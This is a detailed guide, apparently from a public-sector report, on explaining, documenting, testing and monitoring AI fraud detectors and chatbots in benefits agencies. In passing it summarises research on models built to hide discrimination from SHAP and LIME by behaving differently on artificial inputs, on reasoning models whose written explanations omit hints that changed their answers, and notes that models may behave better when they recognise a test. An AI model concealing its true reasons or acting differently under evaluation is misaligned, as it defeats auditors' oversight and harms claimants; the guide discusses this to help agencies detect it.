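| Link to the general explanation | "Our website describes how the software works and what outside reviewers found." | The agency, with help from **the developer** on the method and criteria |

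The agency can write most of this letter itself. The principal factors are the hardest part, because they require software that can break down an individual score. If an agency discovers after signing the contract that the developer offers no such breakdown, it may be unable to provide everything on the Canadian list.

The letter also depends on good records. A reviewer in June needs the score from May, the data behind it and the version of the model that produced it. The Digital Transformation Agency warns under question 8.3 that prompts, inputs and raw outputs may count as official records, which agencies generally cannot delete or alter. Officials therefore need to arrange storage before launch, especially if the developer's logs expire after a month.

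Article 86 of the AI Act is shorter than the Canadian list. It gives people the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects the person and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

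Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules that the EU postponed. But the provisions that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so claimants will probably get little use out of the article before then.

Until then, Europeans can rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, when a decision is fully automated. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people are entitled to an account of the "procedures and principles" applied to their data, according to Mondaq's *EU's Highest Court Rules on Automated Decision-Making*. Regulators enforce the GDPR's duties in this area. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) describes a €492,000 fine for a financial company in a case about automated decisions on credit card applications.

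### How explanations of complex models work

To name the two factors in the letter, someone must first identify them. With a simple points system, anyone can see how many points each factor added. A complex model may combine hundreds of inputs, so developers use separate software to estimate which ones mattered.

Feature importance is the usual approach. A popular version, SHAP, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a shared result fairly among the players. Suppose the fraud model produces these scores, and the agency flags anything above 70:

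| What the model knows about the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither factor (the average claim) | 20 |
| The income gap only | 60 |
| The change of address only | 39 |
| Both | 89 |

1. If the income gap comes first, it adds 40 points (60 − 20). If it comes second, it adds 50 (89 − 39). The average is 45.
2. If the change of address comes first, it adds 19 points (39 − 20). If it comes second, it adds 29 (89 − 60). The average is 24.
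3. The contributions add up to the score: 20 + 45 + 24 = 89.

This is why the claimant could read in the letter that the income gap counted for about twice as much. With dozens of factors, there are too many orders to try them all, so the software usually samples some or uses a shortcut.

SHAP's weak point is that it has to estimate what the model would do without a given factor. Most models need a value for every input, so the software fills the gap with values from other claims. This can create people who could not exist, such as a full-time employee with no employer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues hid discrimination by building models that relied on race when scoring real people but switched to a harmless factor when the input looked artificial. Explanations from SHAP and a similar method, LIME, often listed the harmless factor, although SHAP was harder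 to fool. The benefits agency's supplier is probably not cheating, but the experiment shows that a plausible list of factors can be wrong.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. It suits claimants because it tells them what to check or correct, and it does not reveal the whole model. It also meets the Digital Transformation Agency's suggestion that explanations be contrastive, showing why the system gave one result instead of another. But several counterfactuals can be true at once. In the example, the score would have fallen to 39 without the income gap and to 60 without the change of address. Either difference would have prevented the flag, so an agency that mentions only the income gap hides that the flag also depended on the change of address.

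A language model can write out its reasons, which makes its explanations the easiest to get and the most tempting to trust. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

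Another test the same year gave more reassuring results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions without planting hints, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They then measured how often a model justified the same answer to both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did badly on the test with hints, had a rate of only 0.04% when it reasoned at length, compared with 13% for GPT-4o-mini.

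The hint experiment seems more relevant to a benefits agency because it focuses on cases where something that should not have mattered changed the answer. Those are the cases in which a claimant most needs a true explanation. All of these models are old, and newer ones may do better, but an agency would still need to test the model it uses.

The Dutch data protection authority takes a strict view of explanation in its draft guidelines on fully automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) dates the draft to 21 April, with comments open until 26 May. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* reports that the authority does not accept a language model's account of itself as a valid explanation. The authority also doubts that any current technique can adequately explain the most opaque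 models, and it expects organisations to work out before deployment whether they can meet their duty to explain.

Ruling out self-explanation may be too strict for low-stakes uses, but the advice on timing is sound. To test explanations during the pilot, the agency could take 200 flagged claims, replace the factor that each explanation names as most important with a typical value, and score the claims again. If the scores barely change, the explanations are wrong. For a language model, staff could remove the fact it cited from the file and run the case again several times. If the explanations fail these tests, the agency could compare the model with a simple points system, which may catch slightly less fraud but lets staff see exactly how each score was calculated.

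### Whether a legal reason is enough

Some officials would reply that none of this is necessary. The claimant in the letter did not qualify because the household earned $180 a month too much. That is the legal reason, and a tribunal can check it against the payslips. The reason would be the same if a caseworker had picked the file at random. These officials would add that nobody expects a human official to describe what happened in their brain.

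In *What rights do people have?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to avoid overly technical accounts of algorithms or code, because these make decisions harder to understand. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that EU public law requires detailed reasoning, which they regard as a precondition for any human review. But they emphasise the information and data behind a decision, so an agency could meet much of that requirement without revealing the model's inner workings.

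The reply works for the refusal in the example because an officer decided on evidence that the claimant can see and dispute. It does not work if the agency suspends payment as soon as the flag appears, because the score is then the reason for the suspension, and a letter citing "irregularities in your claim" would conceal that. The reply also does not address complaints about selection. If the model flags people who have recently moved, and refugees move more often than others, investigators could treat refugees unfairly even if every refusal is legally correct.

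The agency can therefore decide how much to explain by asking whether the decision would stand on the other evidence alone. If so, the legal reason and a short account of the system's role may be enough for most claimants. If not, the claimant needs to know what produced the score. The agency should keep the breakdown of the score in both cases, since it cannot know in advance which claimants will allege discrimination.

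### What governments actually publish

Canada publishes the most about individual systems. Its published assessments show the answers, the score and the resulting level, and the one for the Employment Insurance workload model is 20 pages long. Departments also update some assessments. The Government of Canada's portal shows that the border agency released an assessment of Remote Reporting, a smartphone app with facial recognition, in November 2024 and changed the record in February 2026.

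*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports only 22 of these assessments as of August 2024, more than four years after compliance became compulsory. The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada. Some of the shortfall is legitimate, because the directive excludes older systems and those that play no part in administrative decisions. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays several benefits.

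The Government of Canada has since published an early version of a broader AI register, which it compiled from sources that include impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. It probably did not have a complete list of its AI systems before, since it had to draw on such sources to make one.

The UK uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe a tool's purpose, workings, data and human oversight. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025. That was a poor result a year after the government announced the requirement, though the collection has grown since. Because the records cover individual tools, a complete one is more useful to a claimant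 than a statement about a whole department.

Australia has almost fully complied with a much weaker requirement. Each agency under the AI policy must publish a transparency statement about its use of AI in general, but details of individual use cases are optional. Information Age reported that 55 agencies met the deadline of 28 February 2025. By June 2026, ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, an automated tracker, had counted statements from 112 of 126 agencies. Of the remaining 14, 11 were exempt and three had not published.

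The quality of the statements is much less impressive. ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research centre, found that they were often hard to locate and varied greatly in detail, and that very few had a clear, direct link. The ANU Cybernetics tracker, which also checks for shared template language, found no original wording in the federal health department's statement.

Even the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, leaves a good deal out of its statement. It discloses that it uses AI to assess applications and make recommendations to a human decision-maker. It suggests that this could reduce human bias but gives no test results, and it keeps the details of its use cases in an internal register. The Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in use or development in early 2025, according to Information Age. Its statement offered only broad descriptions such as "fraud detection",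 without showing whether the AI works.

A general statement can still help journalists and members of parliament ask better questions. For claimants, a page on each significant system would be more useful. For the fraud detector, the agency could publish information it already needs for the assessment: how many claims the detector flags a year, how many of those turn out to be honest, which kinds of data it uses, what reviewers found and how to complain.

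### Grounds for withholding information

Agencies have some good reasons to keep details private. The Digital Transformation Agency lets officials limit or withhold information about a use case that is still experimental. They can also do so if publication could harm national security or law enforcement, significantly increase fraud or cybersecurity risks, reveal trade secrets, or breach a contract or secrecy law. Together, these grounds could cover almost any fraud detector. Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026), in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, warn that broad exceptions in access to information and data protection law make it easier for states to withhold information of public interest.

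The usual argument for secrecy about fraud detection is that people would use what they learned to avoid being caught. The risk depends on which details the agency publishes. If claimants knew that the software ignored income gaps below 15%, some would under-report their income by 14%. Knowing that it compares claims with payroll records helps them much less, since they cannot easily change what their employer reports, and may even discourage fraud. Error rates and complaint figures are of almost no use to fraudsters.

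The agency could therefore keep the threshold and exact weights private and publish the rest. It needs to take similar care with the individual letter, because the Canadian draft mentions scoring and weights as possible parts of an explanation, and a group of fraudsters could compare many letters to work out the model's rules. Ranking the factors in words, as the model letter does, reduces that risk. Investigating some claims at random also reduces it, because then no set of answers guarantees that a claim will escape a check.

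Trade secrets are a weaker reason, at least for withholding the whole explanation. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* says that, under the EU court's 2025 ruling, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person receives. This protects legitimate secrets without letting the company decide what to withhold. But the process is slow, and a tenant in arrears may not be able to wait.

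If the benefits agency signs a contract that makes test results confidential, it can later cite that contract as its reason for not publishing them. It should negotiate a right to publish before it signs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems for audits, investigations and court cases, and to authorise outside experts to review them. This allows someone independent to check the software even when the public cannot see it.

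National security is the hardest case because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a claim of danger is true. Canada's central policy exempts national security systems from the directive, but the Government of Canada advises departments to meet every requirement they can without causing harm and to withhold only the details that would cause it. It notes that some departments can still publish an assessment because the questionnaire avoids sensitive information. A benefits agency could take the same approach and record why it withholds each item, so that a reviewer with access to the full file can check the reason.

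## What evidence developers can supply

The benefits agency depends on the company that sells the fraud detector for many of its answers. The assessing officer has to decide which documents to ask for and how much each one proves.

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence for a particular use to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
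| Supplier statement | What the company is willing to claim | Whether the claim is true | What does the company think the system is for? |
| Model or system card | The developer's account of purpose, limits and tests | The agency's own setting, and whatever the developer omitted | Has the developer ruled out this use? |
| Dataset documentation | Where the data came from and how people labelled it | How well the model performs | Does the data resemble the agency's claims? |
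| Benchmark score | Performance on a shared set of tasks | Performance on other tasks | Which models deserve a closer look? |
| Test on the agency's own data | Error rates on past claims | What staff do with the output | Does the system meet the acceptance criteria? |
| Outside evaluation | A result that the developer did not produce | Anything beyond the evaluator's task and access | Does the developer's account hold up? |
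| Safety case | Whether the evidence adds up to a claim about harm | Hazards that nobody thought of | Why should anyone believe this use is safe? |
| Records from earlier deployments | What happened to real people | Differences between the earlier customer and this one | What went wrong elsewhere, and did anyone fix it? |

The ranking of these types of evidence depends on how relevant each is to the intended use and what it is based on. An outside evaluation of a model's general knowledge is less useful to a housing office than the office's own test of the model on past claims, and a safety case based on brochures is no more reliable than the brochures.

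### Supplier statements and model cards

Suppliers typically make claims such as "Our detector is 95% accurate and governments worldwide trust it." The simplest way to test such a claim is to ask the company to put it in the contract. Under question 6.3 of the Australian form, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests that officials review any warranties the supplier will give, for instance that the system suits the intended use, has no defects, and was made with reasonable care and skill. If a company advertises 95% accuracy but will not warrant 85%, officials should probably plan for 85% or less.

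The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the developer's promotional materials, along with its instructions and technical documentation. If a company's brochure offers the detector for housing claims, the company would struggle to argue later that housing was never part of the detector's intended purpose.

A model card describes a model, while a system card also covers the filters and other parts around it. The company selling the agency's chatbot has probably built it on another developer's language model and added its own instructions, housing documents and filters. The developer's card describes the model before those additions, so it cannot show that the chatbot gives claimants the right deadline. It can still rule out a use, because a developer may forbid customers to use its model for benefit decisions.

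US federal agencies now have a minimum list of documents to request when they buy language models. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, its model, system or data cards, resources for users, and a way to send feedback. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) also lists summaries of the training process, known risks and mitigations, and benchmark scores among the requested information. Depending on the use, agencies may also ask about the vendor's standing instructions to the model and about changes that third parties have made. They should avoid demanding the model's weights,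 the numbers that determine its behaviour.

The memorandum also covers language models inside other products, such as the agency's chatbot. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that the memorandum allows for a reseller knowing less than the original developer. That is realistic, but it gives resellers an easy excuse for incomplete answers. An agency can ask the reseller to get the missing answers from the developer before the tender closes.

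The list is a sensible starting point for agencies in other countries too. But it is meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, and a model that is both can still misread a payslip. The memorandum also lapses two years after it was issued unless OMB extends it.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers of large general-purpose models disclose, using 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a mean score of 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

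The fall in the average score overstates how much more secretive the companies became, because the researchers also changed the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine average about 50. Even so, seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower than before. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

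Some of the missing information is needed for an assessment. Most companies disclosed little about their training data. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size, architecture and the kinds of input they accept. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee good documentation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released weights but ranked in the bottom half.

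Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher. On the indicators about how they build their models, the four in that group averaged around five times as many points as the rest. This could be because business customers ask for documents before they buy, though four companies are too few to be sure. An agency should still ask for more than a company publishes on its website. The index measures what companies disclose, so a high score does not mean that a model works well or that the disclosures are accurate.

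### Dataset documentation and the EU's two sets of documents

Dataset documentation should cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how people labelled it. Labelling deserves the most attention for a fraud detector, because "fraud" in the training data could mean a court conviction, an admission, or an investigator's untested suspicion. If it means suspicion, the agency should give more weight to a test on claims that its own staff selected at random and investigated.

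EU law will require developers of high-risk systems to write much of this down in two sets of documents. Article 13 of the AI Act covers the instructions for use, which the deployer receives. Annex IV covers the technical documentation, which the developer writes for regulators and the bodies that certify products. The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the instructions to contain the following:

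| Content of the instructions for use (Article 13) | Qualifier in the Act | What the benefits agency could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's identity and contact details | None | Report faults |
| Intended purpose | None | Check that it covers housing claims |
| Accuracy and its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity, with known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them | None | Compare the figures with its own test |
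| Circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may threaten health, safety or fundamental rights | None | Start its hazard analysis |
| The system's ability to provide information that explains its output | "Where applicable" | Plan its letters to claimants |
| Performance for particular people or groups | "When appropriate" | Find groups that need a separate test |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data | "When appropriate" | Check that its payroll records fit |
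| Information for interpreting the output | "Where applicable" | Train caseworkers |
| Changes that the developer planned when it first assessed conformity | "If any" | Know which updates to expect |
| Human oversight measures | None | Design the caseworkers' review |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | None | Set a budget |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | "Where relevant" | Keep records for appeals |

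The qualifiers apply to some of the most useful entries. A developer could decide that separate results for self-employed claimants were not "appropriate" and leave them out. The agency should ask for a reason whenever a qualified entry is missing, and record the answer.

Annex IV has nine headings:

1. A general description of the system, including its purpose, version, hardware, connections to other software and user interface, and the instructions for use.
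2. How the developer built it: methods, third-party components, design choices and assumptions, architecture, computing resources, data, oversight measures, planned changes, cybersecurity, and the testing procedures, with dated and signed test reports.
3. How it functions and how people can monitor and control it, including its limits, its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes.
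4. Why the performance metrics suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's lifetime.
7. The technical standards that the developer applied, or what it did instead.
8. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the developer states that the system complies with the Act.
9. The arrangements for evaluating performance after sale, including the monitoring plan.

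The second and fourth headings contain what an assessing officer would most like to read. The agency might learn from the instructions that the detector has a specificity of 99%. The test report would show how many claims that figure was based on, which year and country they came from, and what threshold was used. The developer has to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years, but Article 13 does not entitle the deployer to it. An agency that wants the test reports therefore has to ask for them in the contract.

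Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may fill in a simplified form instead. This seems fair to start-ups, but the agency may need to ask a small supplier for more evidence, because its fraud detector can hurt as many people as a large company's.

An agency may also have to wait for these instructions. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An agency that buys a detector now could use it for more than three years before the law entitles the agency to any of these instructions, unless the contract requires them.

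### Why benchmark scores transfer poorly

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Developers often quote benchmark scores, which help a buyer draw up a shortlist but are poor evidence that a system suits a particular job.

Contamination, which happens when test questions end up in the training data, can inflate a model's benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 200 of them were in a model's training data. If the model answers 95% of those correctly and 60% of the rest, it scores 67%. It would rank above a better model that scores 65% without having trained on any of the questions. Developers can contaminate a benchmark by accident, because people discuss popular test questions online and those discussions can end up in training data. Unpublished questions are the best protection, and buyers who write their own tests already have it.

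The task tested may also differ from the task the system will perform. A high score in a law exam is weak evidence that a system can read payslips or explain one country's housing rules. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a similar problem in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses a model to find damaged buildings in aerial and satellite images. Officials found that it did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to become less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. A single overall accuracy figure would not have revealed either problem.

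Finally, the developer may have run the benchmark with a different configuration from the one the agency will use. A score from a model's slowest and most expensive setting does not measure its performance at the cheaper setting an agency can afford for thousands of enquiries a day.

Benchmark figures also need close reading. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

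A rate of 59% would not mean that 59% of a model's answers were wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model has a rate of 59% and another has a rate of 4%, and that each faces 1,000 questions:

| | Model with a 59% rate | Model with a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 177 | 20 |
| Questions declined | 123 | 480 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers given | 20% | 4% |

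For a chatbot that tells people about rent deadlines, the model with fewer wrong answers looks safer if someone can help the 480 people it turns away. But the agency's chatbot could look up the housing rules, so it would lack the relevant fact less often than a model answering from memory, and neither model's error rate predicts how often the chatbot would mislead a claimant.

An overall ranking can hide such differences. An agency that switches to a model because it ranks higher on a general index could get a chatbot that guesses more.

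Models sometimes recognise a test as a test, so good behaviour during one may overstate how well they behave in ordinary use.

Benchmarks can still help the agency decide what to look for in its own test. A model that guesses freely about general knowledge, for example, is likely to do the same about housing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, runs the leading models through the same performance tests over time. Its officials told GAO that this helps them judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Repeating the same tests works well for this because GSA is comparing models, not certifying one for a particular job. Officials from NIST told GAO that well-defined universal tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

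### Testing without access to the model

A deployer can test a system without access to its code, model or data. When a US agency lacks that access, Office of Management and Budget memo M-25-21 requires it to use other test methods, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or sending evaluation data to the vendor and getting the results back.

Querying works well for finding out what affects a score. The agency could submit 500 past claims twice, changing only the claimant's surname the second time. If the detector always gives identical claims the same score, any difference must come from the name. A chatbot's answers vary even when the question is the same, so staff would first need to repeat some questions to see how much variation to expect. Querying is worse at finding rare faults, and it cannot reveal what was in the training data.

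Sending data to the vendor suits a larger test. Suppose the agency uses the 2,000 randomly selected claims that its staff investigated in the earlier example, 40 of which were fraudulent.

1. Staff remove names and other details that the model does not need, and check that they may lawfully share the rest.
2. They send the claims without the outcomes, so the company does not know which 40 were fraudulent.
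3. The company returns a score for every claim within a day, along with the model version and the threshold.
4. Staff compare the scores with the outcomes and calculate the error rates themselves.
5. They keep a second batch of investigated claims that the company has never seen, for use after the next update.

The second step stops the company from adjusting its threshold to fit the answers. The short deadline makes it harder to have people check the claims by hand. Forty frauds are too few to measure precisely how often the detector misses fraud, but nearly 2,000 honest claims should give a good estimate of how often it wrongly flags them.

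A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets a stricter standard for independent evaluations. According to GAO, it states that agencies should use test data that the vendor cannot access and that is as similar as possible to the data in live use. This is hard when the vendor hosts the model, because the vendor can then see every claim the agency submits. Running the model on the agency's own computers would solve the problem. Where that is impossible, withholding the outcomes and using each batch only once is a reasonable compromise.

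### Outside evaluations

An outside evaluation is valuable mainly because the evaluator does not profit from the sale. The evaluator may also have skills that the agency lacks. Officials at all five departments and agencies that GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists. A team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because it had too little technical expertise.

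Before relying on an evaluation, the assessing officer should find out who paid for it, which version and settings the evaluator tested, what access the evaluator had, and whether the developer could stop or delay publication. An evaluator who could only send queries may have missed faults that someone with the training data would have found. Even a thorough and independent evaluation may have been done for a different purpose. For example, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation plans to work with federal agencies and companies to evaluate the security of commercial systems. A good result would help answer the agency's question about attacks, but not its question about self-employed claimants.

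An agency can also commission its own evaluation. The US Army's Project Linchpin has a contract for test and evaluation services that is separate from its contracts with model suppliers. A benefits agency could give an outside laboratory its investigated claims and the acceptance criteria to test a copy of the detector. The detector's supplier would not see the claims, and the agency would not need its own data scientists. Several agencies buying the same product could share the cost, though each would still need results for its own caseload.

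### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to include an explanation of why the results mean that people will not come to harm.

For the fraud detector, the main claim might be that wrong flags leave no more than 100 honest households a year without a payment. The argument could have these steps:

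| Step in the argument | Evidence | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The detector wrongly flags about 980 honest claims a year | A test on the agency's past claims | Next year's claims will be similar |
| Caseworkers clear at least 90% of those before any payment stops, leaving 98 | Known wrong flags that the agency plants in the queue | Caseworkers take as much care over real cases |
| The detector cannot stop a payment in any other way | A check of its account permissions | Nobody widens the permissions later |

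Suppose caseworkers catch 24 of 30 planted wrong flags (80%), as in the earlier example. About 196 households would then go unpaid, and the argument would fail at its second step. The agency would know that a slightly better model will not be enough. It could improve the caseworkers' review, or keep paying people until an investigator finds evidence of fraud.

The example also shows why a developer cannot write the whole safety case. The developer can supply evidence for the detector's error rate, but the caseworkers and the payment system are part of the agency. A developer's safety case for a general-purpose model is even less directly related to the agency's decision.

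The main danger with a safety case is that its writers start by assuming the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. To guard against this, an agency could ask someone outside the project to write the strongest argument that the system is unsafe, then require the developer to answer it in the safety case.

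### Records from earlier deployments

If another housing agency has used the same detector for two years, its records may be the best evidence available. They can show what tests miss, such as how busy caseworkers treat the flags and how often the payroll data arrives late. The assessing officer should ask for the number of claims and flags, the share of flags that fell on honest claims, and records of complaints, successful appeals, faults and shutdowns.

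Twelve complaints in a year could mean that the detector rarely makes mistakes, or that claimants never knew about the detector. Companies tend to offer satisfied customers as references, so the agency should ask for a list of every public body that has used the product, including those that stopped.

Agencies often fail to record lessons from their AI purchases. The US Government Accountability Office studied 13 such purchases at four agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration. None of the four systematically collected lessons from its purchases, and their policies did not require it. The sample does not represent the whole government.

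The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a suicide prevention tool called SoKAT in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although the department has several other AI purchases in the same field. FEMA officials told their vendor about the model's trouble with dwelling types but did not document it either. FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months. An agency that asked for FEMA's records on the model might find no mention of the problem.

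GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons and submit them to a shared repository that GSA manages. The agencies agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The repository could be very useful to later buyers if officials also report failed purchases, which they may be reluctant to do.

Developers' public reporting is patchy. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models in use, and found uneven progress. It also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead developers to share information privately. Reporting privately to a regulator may improve safety, but it doesn't inform a housing agency that is choosing a chatbot.

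### Putting evidence and access into the contract

M-25-22 advises US agencies to decide early whether a purchase is likely to support a high-impact use, and to tell vendors in the tender which documents they must provide. Question 6.3 of Australia's assessment lists many points to settle with a supplier, and the Digital Transformation Agency also publishes a contract template and model clauses for AI. The table combines some of these with American and Canadian rules.

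| What the agency will need | Term to negotiate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to hold responsible if the product fails | Warranties, and a clear division of liability | Australia, question 6.3 |
| Tests of each new version | A versioning process, with notice and time to test | Australia asks how the supplier handles versions; the notice period is a sensible addition |
| Records for audits and appeals | A list of the records that the supplier must provide | Australia, question 6.3 |
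| The version that made a disputed decision | Delivery of every released version | Canada's directive |
| An expert's opinion on the software | The right to authorise outside reviewers | Canada's directive |
| Control over claimants' data | No use of the data to improve commercial products without express permission | United States, M-25-21 |
| Freedom to change suppliers | Terms that prevent dependence on one vendor | United States, M-25-21 and M-25-22 |

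Canada's access clause is the strongest of these. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive, a department that uses proprietary software must receive and safeguard every released version. If a claimant challenges a decision from two years ago, the department can rerun the version used at the time. The right to access and test the software covers only specific proceedings such as audits and court cases, so a department that wants to run routine monthly tests should negotiate that separately.

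The clause is more practical for a fraud detector than for a chatbot. A small company can deliver a copy of its detector, but the developer of a leading language model is unlikely to provide the weights, and OMB advises American agencies not to insist on them. For a hosted model, the agency could instead ask the developer to keep old versions available for a fixed period and give notice before retiring them.

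GAO describes agencies whose contracts lacked such terms. FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for natural disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing terms did not let FEMA require the vendor to run tests after the award. In the damage assessment project, FEMA had not obtained certain data rights, so it could not share the model's outputs with its federal and state partners. Early contracts for the Defense Department's Maven programme lacked clear requirements, which made vendors hard to hold to account. Having learned from this, officials began to write performance measures into later contracts, and they gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases.

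Agencies can also acquire AI without anyone having asked for evidence about it. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not requested. A standard contract term would address this by requiring suppliers to disclose any AI feature and leave it switched off until the agency has assessed it.

A small agency may have little power to change a large developer's standard terms. It can join a larger government contract, though FEMA's experience suggests checking the testing terms first. It can also record the missing evidence as a risk in the assessment. It can then limit the system to uses where errors do little harm, or choose another supplier.

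Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that some contracts take two years to award. By then, the winning bidder may have retired the model described in its test report. The agency should therefore make final acceptance depend on a new test of the delivered version, using previously unseen claims.

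## From assessment to monitoring after deployment

An acceptance test checks the fraud detector on past claims, in the version the company delivered. After launch, the claimants, the housing rules and the model can all change, so a system that met every criterion in March may fail one by September. The assessment already contains most of what the benefits agency needs to notice such a failure, because many of its answers are predictions that staff can compare with what happens.

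### Turning answers into limits

An acceptance criterion becomes a metric with a limit. A named hazard becomes a category in the incident log, so that staff file the third case under the same heading as the first. A promise to explain decisions becomes a complaint channel, since claimants are often the first to find out that an explanation is wrong. For the fraud detector, the monitoring plan might look like this, with limits invented for the example:

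| Answer in the assessment | What staff watch | Limit | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of the flags are right | Share of flags that fell on honest claims, by month of flag | Over 50% | The accountable owner stops new flags until the detector passes a retest |
| The detector finds at least 65% of fraud | Random investigations, pooled over a year | Under 65% | The head of investigations adds random checks and asks the company for a fix |
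| Fewer than 1% of scores land on the wrong file | 300 files a month, plus a separate sample of people who have changed their name | One mix-up | The data manager traces the cause the same day |
| Caseworkers clear at least 90% of wrong flags before a payment stops | Wrong flags planted in the queue | Under 90% over a quarter | The claims manager keeps paying all flagged claimants until the rate recovers |
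| Hazard: payroll data arrives late | Number of flags | Twice the usual in a day, or 66 in a week | Software holds the flags; the duty officer checks the data feed |
| Hazard: an honest household goes without money | Incident log, under "payment wrongly stopped" | One case for repair; over 100 a year for a review of the process | A payments officer restores the money that day and records the cause |
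| Claimants can learn why the software picked their claim | Complaints about the reason given | One false reason, or five unclear ones in a month | The appeals manager corrects the letter and checks similar ones |
| The company announces new versions | Version number on every score; weekly rerun of 200 fixed claims | Any unexplained change | The accountable owner holds new flags and starts a reassessment |

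Officials should fill in the last column before launch, while nobody is under pressure to keep the detector running. The people named there need authority to act without calling a meeting. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, Australian policy requires a governance body or senior executive to oversee the repair of AI incidents, but a household that has missed a rent payment cannot wait for a board to meet. In the example, the payments officer therefore restores the money first and reports afterwards.

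Measures that are easy to count may not reveal harm. Australia's Department of Finance monitors AI adoption, training completion, productivity and AI-related incidents, according to its transparency statement in the ANU Cybernetics tracker. Of these, only incidents would reveal harm, and only if somebody recognised and reported it. The department may have better measures for individual systems, but a benefits agency that monitored only these measures would not know its detector's error rate.

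### Data drift and concept drift

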